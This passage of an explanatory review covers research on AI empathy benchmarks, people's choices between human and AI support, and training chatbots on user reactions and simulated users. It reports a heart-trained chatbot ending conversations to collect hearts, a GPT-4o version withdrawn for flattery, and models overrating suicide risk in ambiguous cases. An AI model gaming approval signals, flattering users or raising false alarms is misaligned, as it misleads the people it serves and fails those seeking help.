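More accurate models were not always worse at dialogue, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model and came third in Chinese dialogue, while Qwen3 came last in English on both accuracy and dialogue rating. The rank correlation between the two measures is about −0.3 in each language, but with nine models that is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

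One item shows how the replies differed. A woman took the day off for her wedding anniversary and cooked a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply picked out the contrast that makes the story painful. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

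### How much depends on the judge and the format

The judge in FACET was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models being compared. Lv and colleagues hid the models' names and had it judge each pair of replies in both orders, but neither precaution stops a model from favouring replies in its own style. Gemini's middling rank in English suggests any such bias was limited.

The team chose Gemini after comparing seven candidate judges with three psychologists on 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5 matched the psychologists slightly better overall (0.67 against Gemini's 0.64). Gemini was the most consistent across the five qualities and by far the best at judging naturalness, though its kappa for naturalness was only 0.57.

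The judge's instructions also matter. They penalised English replies of more than 300 words and counted structured phrasing and more than three suggestions as unnatural. These preferences are reasonable for someone in distress, but GPT-5 tends to write replies with all of these features. It came second of the nine models on English coping advice, with a rating of 1,474, but last on English naturalness, with 604. Its low average therefore reflects its style more than its understanding of what might help.

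If manner is the problem, a short instruction might fix much of it, and *HEART* (2026) supplies some evidence that it does. That test uses 300 emotional-support dialogues, most of them several turns long, and models write the supporter's next message. The prompt limited them to three sentences. GPT-5 ranked first of 16 models, Kimi K2 fifth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the best human replies. The dialogues and judges differ from FACET's, so this is no controlled comparison of long and short replies. Even so, a model that moves from near the bottom to the top can hardly have a fixed level of conversational skill that both tests measured. (Some of the researchers behind *HEART* work at Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second.)

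Unlike FACET, *HEART* also included people. Twelve contributors, some of them clinicians, wrote replies to the same dialogues under the same length limit. Human raters who didn't know the source preferred the model's reply in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, with the rest tied. The people used a wider range of approaches, while the models relied heavily on reassurance and encouragement. In 20 dialogues where the other speaker was angry or rejected help, people more often named the tension or set a boundary. The models tended to keep reassuring, and the leading models only matched the average person on these dialogues.

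Both tests stop after one reply. Neither can detect whether a model notices that its first attempt went wrong.

### Feelings that people hide

**Hidden emotion recognition** means identifying a feeling that someone's words conceal, for example through politeness or sarcasm. In one FACET item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", talks only about seniority and suggests no improvements. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?"

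Taken literally, the question asks for advice. The experts' answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, because the question politely points out that the critic has nothing to offer. Most models answered "grievance", which Lv and colleagues describe as mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt. They suggest that people often write openly about feeling wronged but tend to leave resistance to a superior implicit in who is speaking to whom. If so, text would leave a gap in what models can learn from it, much as it does with annoyance at couples who kiss in cinemas.

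Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones in both English and Chinese, and none scored above 38.3 per cent on hidden emotions in English. Lv and colleagues call this a universal bottleneck. In Chinese, though, the models averaged 47 per cent on hidden emotions and 48 per cent on predicting feelings from a plain description of events, so the two tasks were about equally hard for them.

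The scoring is also strict. Models choose from 62 labels, including anger, irritability, annoyance, resentment, dissatisfaction, aversion and frustration, and must match the experts' choice exactly. A model that detects hostility behind the junior colleague's question but labels it "annoyance" is marked wrong. Lv and colleagues give no human scores, so nobody knows how many people would pick the expected label. The older models that averaged 81 per cent on earlier emotional intelligence tests mostly chose from a handful of options.

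The English scores may also be too low because some of the test's English is oddly worded. Lv and colleagues checked the two versions by back-translation, which means translating items into the other language and back to see whether the meaning survives. They don't say which language came first, but the odd wording suggests it was Chinese, as does their choice of the 62 labels partly for relevance to Chinese expression. In one item, a wife catches her husband messaging an ex-girlfriend and says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" She presumably means "Shall I leave you two alone?", which would be unmistakably sarcastic in English.

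All nine models, including the four from American companies, scored 11 to 26 points lower in English on hidden emotions. The average drop was 18 points, compared with 5 points for predicting feelings from events. Imperfect translation would produce roughly this pattern, because subtext, unlike events, depends on exact wording.

### Judging how serious a crisis is

In the crisis items, models read a short case and place the person's risk of suicide on a five-level scale, from passive thoughts of death to an attempt or preparations for one. The differences between models were larger here than on any other fixed-answer task. Gemini scored 77 per cent in Chinese and 72 in English, and GPT-5 scored 73 and 64. GLM-4.5 scored 34 per cent in Chinese, where guessing would give 20.

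Models struggled most with the middle risk levels, because those cases contain conflicting signs. One describes a fifteen-year-old boy who cries at night and has written a worrying note, but is keeping up at school and has just invited classmates to a basketball game. Most models overrated the danger in these cases. Several gave a raised risk level to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, apparently because of a few negative phrases.

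Lv and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises a missed crisis more than a false alarm. That is plausible, and probably the right priority for a chatbot, but a user who complains about a bad week and receives emergency advice may stop confiding in it. The accuracy score doesn't measure how well a model balances these risks, because it counts rating a case one level too high and missing an imminent attempt as equal errors. A live conversation would be harder still, because the note and the basketball game might come up weeks apart, or only one of them might come up at all.

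### Does preference training produce an imitation of empathy?

To explain their results, Lv and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may teach models to favour "stochastic empathy", a statistical imitation of how caring people talk, over reasoning about emotions. In support, they report that models which relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" received lower ratings for empathy and naturalness.

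The suggestion may be right, but FACET can't establish it. The nine models differ in size, training text, language mix and fine-tuning as well as in how their makers used human preferences. The models that did best in dialogue are also finished chatbots, so if preference training makes replies formulaic, some other factor must explain why it harmed Kimi-k2 so much less. The judge was also instructed to mark down stock phrases, which partly explains the low ratings for replies that contain them.

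A fair test would vary only the preference training. Researchers could take one model before and after that training, or train copies of it on different raters' choices, and compare both accuracy and replies. Anthropic researchers made a similar before-and-after comparison of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the method is practical for a company with access to its own models. A later section covers the related question of whether training for warmth reduces accuracy, for which there is better evidence.

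### Predicting what one person wants to hear

FACET's users are fictional, and a reply counts as good if it meets the experts' criteria. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real conversations, judged by the people who had them. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with unnamed chatbots on randomly assigned topics such as money and friends. At each turn, they recorded their mood, marked what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred, and wrote the reply they would have liked. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict these answers from the conversations. Most of these models were newer than FACET's.

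The models identified moods about equally well but differed much more in predicting which of two replies a participant preferred. Opus 4.7 was best at this, with 64.6 per cent correct where guessing would give 50. Yet it came last at predicting, yes or no, whether the participant wanted a reply to do a particular thing. For five of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the predicted rankings of replies had a slight negative correlation, on average, with the participants' own. One of the replies was always written by the participant, so a model that favours polished chatbot prose would tend to get comparisons with that reply wrong.

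This is better evidence than FACET's that the skills are separate, because the same people supplied all the answers and the pattern persists in newer models. But there were only eleven people, all native English speakers. The task is also hard for humans. Three annotators tried it on seven of the conversations and got between 50 and 72 per cent of the preferences right, so the best annotator beat the models and the worst did no better than guessing.

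Models were worse at tracking the moods of the five participants who had a mental health diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for near misses, the average score was 0.20 for them and 0.31 for the others, and the gap appeared in all eleven models. Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the standard list of mood words suits these participants less well. Alternatively, the models may predict typical reactions, which these participants have less often. Giving the models each participant's psychological profile didn't improve most models' overall scores, which suggests that a short description can't replace knowing someone. *EmoHarbor* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 20 models that talked with simulated users. The models were good at generic empathy but struggled to fit their support to the individual.

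### The AI empathy choice paradox

Even when people like what a model writes, many would rather hear from a person. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, call this the **AI empathy choice paradox**. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that did come from that source. In the fourth, participants described events from their own lives and received replies written for them. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in every study except the third, which reused replies from earlier research.

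| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

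AI was rated higher for overall quality in Study 1 and for empathy in the other studies. It led by similar amounts in ratings of how much a reply made people feel heard.

The preference for choosing humans and AI's lead in empathy ratings are both modest. People chose a human about six times in ten, and roughly a quarter of the participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose AI most of the time. AI's lead shrank to about a fifth of a point against carefully selected human replies, and in Study 4 whether a reply came from AI or a human explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in empathy ratings. The large leads in Studies 1 and 2 mostly show that GPT-4o wrote better condolences than undergraduates who had to write forty each.

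Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that outside readers preferred AI replies to those of trained crisis responders. An experiment described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute suggests why people may still want a human. Participants read AI-written replies, some labelled as human. They found replies that expressed shared feeling or care more empathetic when they believed a person had written them, but the label made almost no difference for replies that showed understanding.

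Effort may not be part of the explanation. Taking trouble over a message shows that the writer cares, but Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether they believed this or answered as though the AI were a person. Cameron says in the same interview that he might accept a clumsier reply from a close friend, because the friend knows him. None of the four studies could test that, because every human reply came from a stranger.

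The ratings record what a person thinks of a message just after reading it. They are good evidence that a model can write messages that people find kind. They don't measure whether the model understood the situation, whether its advice was sound, or whether the person felt better the next day.

Another problem is that participants rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI with the same person's ratings of humans, which controls for differences between AI enthusiasts and sceptics but not for differences between occasions. Someone might want a human after a death in the family and settle for AI after a dull day at work, and it is much harder to write a good reply about the death.

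### Live conversations

Random assignment deals with that problem. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to tell a human or an AI about it. They were then randomly assigned one or the other, and told which, before a five-minute text conversation began. The human listeners were other participants and had the same instructions as the AI, which was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

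AI earned higher ratings than the human listeners only among people who had chosen AI. The advantage found in earlier studies may therefore not extend to people who wanted a person and got a chatbot. This is common, for example when friends are asleep or therapists have waiting lists. Expectations probably contribute, since participants had on average expected humans to be more supportive but also more judgemental.

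A longer study tested whether chatting with an AI reduces loneliness. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with an AI "friend" designed to be ideally supportive, or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. A random fellow student probably didn't write more skilful replies than the chatbot, but could become a friend.

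People may nevertheless come to prefer the chatbot. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, talking to an AI made participants more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted to at first. The team also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

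## Can a model learn from the reactions of the people it talks to?

Chatbot companies can collect a huge number of reactions from users without paying anyone to rate replies, and training on these reactions does change how a model behaves. But many reactions are ambiguous, and many messages contain no reaction. A simulated user reacts clearly every time, though not necessarily as a person would.

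### Early experiments with faces and sentiment

Researchers tried training a model on people's reactions before modern chatbots existed. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used webcams to improve a program that drew simple sketches of subjects such as cats and crabs. Software measured the facial expressions of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches, and the team trained the program to draw sketches likely to produce more smiles and fewer frowns. In a later test, people preferred the retrained program's sketches in 2,843 comparisons and the original's in 1,770. The retrained program drew cats with larger, smiling faces. However, people also smiled at the idea of a machine that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble.

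In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded 17 people watching a virtual taxi. The viewers earned money when it picked up passengers and lost money when it hit things, but nobody told them that a system would learn from their faces. A neural network learned to estimate from their expressions and head movements how good or bad each event had been. Its input didn't include the taxi's actions, so the team could reuse it to evaluate a robot that sorted recycling. The viewers' reactions were a weak signal, though. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank three kinds of event from the reactions, and only one researcher did clearly better than chance.

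*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained dialogue models on implicit signs of what people liked, such as the sentiment of their messages.

### Finding feedback in ordinary chats

Much of the recent work uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who shared their logs in return for free access. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It classified about 82 per cent as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. Most of the neutral messages moved on to a new request, which a person might do after either a good answer or a hopeless one.

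To train a reward model, the team sorted reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (such as a relevant follow-up question) and explicit satisfaction. They discarded the neutral ones and numbered the rest from 1 to 4. The usual method of training a reward model needs two replies to the same message, but a reaction in a chat concerns only one. The WildReward model therefore estimates the chance that a reply will get a reaction above each level, and adds these chances up:

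score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If a reply has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding outright rejection, a 60 per cent chance of also avoiding a correction and a 5 per cent chance of explicit satisfaction, its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.05, or 2.55.

Peng and colleagues also had to correct misleading reactions. Users often complain when a chatbot properly refuses a harmful request, and a system that learned from these complaints without correction would learn that refusing is bad. The team found and fixed 572 such cases among about 186,000. Without these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal in 28.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 90.4 per cent with them.

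With the corrections, the reward models performed about as well as ones trained on paid human comparisons, and better on some tests. They also improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. These results are good evidence that ordinary reactions carry information about the quality of an answer. But the tests mainly cover factual accuracy, coding, mathematics and safety, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can learn from those reactions how to comfort someone.

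#### What counts as a reaction

Estimates of how much feedback users give vary widely, even for the same collection of chats. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified 26.5 per cent of all user messages in WildChat as renewed attempts with feedback, or about 36 per cent of follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

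Different definitions of feedback probably explain most of this. Suppose a chatbot draws a chart and the user asks for a label on one axis. The user may be complaining that the chart is incomplete, or may be happy with it and making a new request. Liu and colleagues count requests for missing information as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues treat a message as neutral unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

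Recognising feedback in users' follow-up messages is itself a test of reading cues, and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, was not good at it. When it labelled every follow-up in a conversation as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, it matched Liu and colleagues' labels 55 per cent of the time. Any system that learns from reactions identified by a language model will also learn from that model's misreadings.

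### Learning from what people write back

A complaint can be more useful than a low score because it often explains what was wrong. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built two training methods on this idea and call them Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

The first method, **user-guided rewrites**, starts with a reply that a user criticised. The model rewrites the reply to address the criticism, and training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. For example, if a user asks for more statistics, training favours the version that includes them.

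The second method covers messages that users didn't follow up. A language model reads a user's past conversations and summarises their preferences in a few sentences. The model being trained then writes 64 replies to a message, a reward model uses the summary to score each one, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. This method learns from reactions only indirectly, because the user never sees the 64 replies.

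Both methods give the model the summary during training and later use, so it can learn that different people want different things. Of 5,000 WildChat users, for example, 50 per cent preferred full answers and 36 per cent preferred concise ones.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using conversations kept out of training. Both methods beat strong alternatives at fitting replies to individual users and at following instructions, and a study with human judges found the same trends. To avoid training on another company's output, the team replaced ChatGPT's side of the WildChat conversations with replies from Llama. The users' complaints were about the original replies, so some of them may not fit the replacements.

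#### When the complaint doesn't help

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had a stronger model rewrite replies using the criticism they had received, then trained a weaker model on the rewrites. The weaker model improved on MTBench, a set of short test questions written by people, but not on WildBench, a set of longer, harder requests from real users.

The team also compared the rewrites with replies that the same stronger model wrote from scratch, without being given the complaint. On conversations from LMSYS, another large collection of chats, a reward model given the complaint preferred the rewrite 48 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a reward model given only the original request.

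One likely reason is that a complaint often contains information that the first message didn't. A user who asks for help with a speech and then objects that the draft is too solemn may be speaking at a birthday party. A lighter draft suits that user but is no better as an answer to the original request, and a model trained to write light speeches will fail a user who is speaking at a funeral. Jin and colleagues' summaries may help by supplying some of the missing information, although a list of someone's general preferences would not include the occasion for a particular speech.

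Praise can mislead a model too. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, some users also used praise to encourage the model to go further. A model that learns to repeat praised replies will learn from these users too.

### Learning from hearts

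Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to its replies. A heart looks unambiguous, and users give one to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then used it, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They made three versions, each giving the hearts a different weight, and tested each on real users with at least a million messages.

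| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The increase is direct evidence from live conversations that a model can learn to write replies that people react to more warmly. The effect is small in absolute terms, since a 28 per cent increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100.

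The last column of the table suggests that the model had learned partly from how people end conversations. People often give a heart to the final message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

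The link between hearts and ending a conversation matters more when the user is unhappy. In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline model offered to listen and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts left out that question and added that tough times are temporary and that help was available elsewhere. A user who wanted to talk might well have preferred the first reply, but would have had less reason to treat it as the end of the conversation and leave a heart.

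The moderate version avoided the repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for hearts only when its reply is also helpful. Training on users' approval has had worse results elsewhere, including a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was so flattering (covered in a later section).

### RLVER: raising a simulated user's emotion score

Users give a heart to one reply in a thousand, and the heart doesn't show why they gave it. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent replaced the human user with a simulated one that reports an emotion score after every reply. They used this simulated user to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had no special training in emotional support.

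Each simulated user has a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the language model playing the user reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation ends when the user's goal is met, the score reaches 0, or ten turns have passed. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

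For example, an invented user called Ana might be a nurse who has missed a promotion. Her goal is to decide whether to speak to her manager, but her hidden intention is to hear someone acknowledge how hard she has worked. Her score starts at 50. The model suggests that she ask for written feedback. The score drops to 40, and Ana answers only, "I suppose so." The model then says it must hurt to be passed over after covering night shifts for months. The score rises to 65, and Ana writes at length about those months. The model asks what she would most like her manager to understand. The score reaches 80, the conversation ends, and the reward is 0.80.

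In a second attempt at the same scenario, the model answers Ana's short reply with more advice. Her score falls from 40 to 20 and then to 0, which ends the conversation with a reward of 0. Training makes the replies from the first attempt more likely and those from the second less likely. The model sees only Ana's messages, so to score well it has to learn that a reply like "I suppose so" means the advice came too soon.

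Wang and colleagues trained models with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without requiring the model to write out its reasoning before replying. They tested the trained models on 100 new emotional-support scenarios and on everyday chat, which the training had not covered.

| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO without reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
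| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (for comparison) | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| OpenAI o3 (for comparison) | 62.7 | 83.0 |

The best version gained 65.9 points on emotional support, coming close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time. Its scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points. The model also praised users more and did more to identify what lay behind their words. It still gave advice rarely, but at better times.

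The trained model gained only 24.3 points on everyday chat, partly because the untrained model already scored higher there and had less room to improve. But it also made less of the possible improvement on chat, 39 per cent compared with 76 per cent on emotional support. It beat o3 by 16.5 points on support and trailed it by 21 on chat. The training seems to have taught the model mainly how to talk to someone who is upset, and less about how to tell what kind of conversation it is in.

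### What one simulated user leaves untested

DeepSeek-V3 played the user by default in both training and evaluation. The test scenarios were new, so the score of 79.2 is evidence of generalisation to new situations. It is not evidence of generalisation to new people, because the same language model judged what was comforting both times. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates a certain gentle turn of phrase, the model being trained will learn to use that phrase and will score higher for it on the test.

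Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning that a researcher can inspect. This makes the score easier to check than a typical reward model's, but the reasoning is still a language model's guess about a simulated person. In earlier work they cite, these scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is some evidence that the scores are meaningful. However, a correlation can weaken once a model is trained to raise the score. Hearts, for example, became a worse sign of a good conversation once a model had learned to say goodbye.

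Wang and colleagues also tested a more reserved simulated user, which accepted fewer of the model's approaches and revealed less about its feelings. The best model scored 59.6 with this user, down from 79.2 with the original, so its skill depended partly on having a forthcoming partner. Training with the reserved user didn't solve the problem, as a model trained that way scored only 44.7 with the same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user who rarely reacts well gives a model too little to learn from early in training.

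In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong, and their hidden intention is to get the other person to agree. A model that questions that belief, however tactfully, risks a lower score, even if a good friend would question it too.

One safeguard is to reward practical success as well as the user's mood. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, did this for a system that helps people complete tasks. After each reply, a simulated user reacts with an emotion scored +1, 0 or −1, and a second reward depends on whether the conversation achieved the user's goal. The system writes several replies at each point, and training compares the reactions to them. If a hotel is full and every possible reply annoys the user, the system learns nothing from the annoyance, because no wording could have prevented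 it.

This training improved task success and users' ratings of the overall experience. In conversations with people, it mainly affected how the system cleared up misunderstandings, asked for clarification and said goodbye. These are modest social skills, but people can easily tell whether a system has them.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. Both groups were given the same set of 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and dealt with the same AI agent, which could look up and change records.

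The simulated users were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent. Simulated users tended to supply every relevant detail at once. When the agent failed, they often suggested another approach, whereas people were more likely to tell the agent that this was ridiculous. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

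The simulated users' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. If a simulated user gives almost everything a high rating, using its reactions as a reward can't teach a model what to avoid.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor to the model that played RLVER's users, came closest to people overall. It scored 76 out of 100 for similarity, while separate groups of people scored 93 compared with each other. It scored only 45 on communication style. RLVER's users have detailed personalities and intentions, which may make them more lifelike than these customers, but instructions of this kind don't always help. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic and others less, and its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

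#### A purpose-built simulated user

An ordinary chatbot may play users poorly because its makers trained it to be helpful and clear. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to play users. It first learned to write the user's side of real conversations, then learned from a collection in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, the team rewarded it for showing 13 habits of real users at suitable moments, such as changing the requirements halfway through or giving unhelpful answers to the agent's questions.

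On one measure of how closely simulated users match real ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Most of the improvement was in how the simulated user paced the conversation and revealed information. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did better than MIMESIS on a measure of social simulation.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 per cent of customer-service tasks with people, but 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading models played the customer. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure for tasks with people, but with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of their gap comes from the newer agent rather than the easier customers. Zhou and colleagues' gap of up to 14 points is the safer estimate because they measured it with a single agent.

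The team then trained some agents with MIMESIS as the user and others with GPT-5.5, and tested them with nine simulated users that none of them had trained with. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Testing with unfamiliar partners, which RLVER's main results lack, makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned one partner's quirks. But all nine partners were language models, which may share quirks that people don't have.

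#### A trial with real people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing test, though not for emotional support. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model instructed to act like a person, and another with the same language model after it had been fine-tuned on messages that real people wrote in WildChat. Then 283 people each used two of the assistants side by side to work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post or personal statement, and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns.

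| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% |

People could not tell the assistant trained with the role-playing user from the untrained one, at least by this measure. Yet training had raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

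The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did improve, and participants often described its writing as more personal and natural. Its advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, which would make sense if it had learned to deal with people rather than to solve problems. Giving the role-playing user a personality trait, such as impatience, helped somewhat on an automated test but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model for the role-playing user made no significant difference, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned user produced a better assistant.

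RLVER also uses a role-playing simulated user, so this result gives reason to doubt that its 65.9-point gain would carry over in full to real people. Some of the gain still might, since RLVER's model started from a much lower score, its simulated users had far more detailed inner lives, and comforting someone is a different task from helping them write. The obvious next experiment is to have people with real troubles talk to the versions of the model from before and after RLVER training, without telling them which is which.

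Assistants trained with simulated users are still rarely tested with real people, and some of the tests are very small. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated users before people tried it. The paper notes that the human study of UserRL, an earlier training system of this kind, had only five participants.

A model fine-tuned on real conversations also learns the habits of the people who had them. In Jin and colleagues' sample, 84.5 per cent of WildChat users preferred serious, formal replies and 4.9 per cent preferred casual or humorous ones. A simulated user built from those chats would poorly represent people who expect a friend to cheer them up with a joke.

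## Can a machine infer a culture's values by watching its members?

A child who sees adults leave the last dumpling on a shared plate soon leaves it too, and may work out that it is rude to take the last of anything. Researchers have tried to get machines to infer what people value from what they do in the same way. In a 2025 experiment, AI agents that learned from two groups of Americans playing a video game differed in generosity in the same direction as the groups. But the groups overlapped heavily, and many different values could explain how they played.

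### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Behaviour cloning trains a system only to copy what people do. If people leave the last dumpling eight times in ten, the system learns to do the same, but that gives it little guidance about whether to take the last chair.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*).

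Designers usually begin by listing **features**, the aspects of a situation that might matter to people. For a driver, these might include speed and distance from pedestrians. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out how hard it would be to decide by hand exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. The computer therefore estimates a **weight** for each feature from people's behaviour. In the version that Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is a weighted sum:

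reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The dumpling needs only two features, "I eat it" and "something is left for others". Many methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. With two options, this gives the same formula that links scores to choices in a reward model:

P(leave it) = sigmoid(weight on leaving − weight on eating)

With both weights at 0, the formula predicts that people leave the dumpling half the time. They actually leave it 80 per cent of the time, so the computer raises the weight on leaving, lowers the weight on eating and predicts again. It repeats this until the weights differ by about 1.4, which gives a prediction of 80 per cent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, gives the general rule that the size of each adjustment depends on how much more often the feature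 occurs in people's behaviour than in the model's.

Tasks with many steps take far more computation, because the computer has to calculate how an agent would behave under each new set of weights before comparing that behaviour with people's.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach as more generalisable than copying because it identifies the key features of what an expert does. A system that values leaving something for others could also leave the last chair, provided its designers defined the feature broadly enough to include chairs.

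### A kitchen with an unfair layout

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a cultural difference. They recruited 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino (born in Latin America or with ancestors from there). Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the team expected them to help more.

Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earned 10 points for every three-onion soup they delivered within 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further. The participant could help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this left less time to make soup. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a bot. It called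 for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

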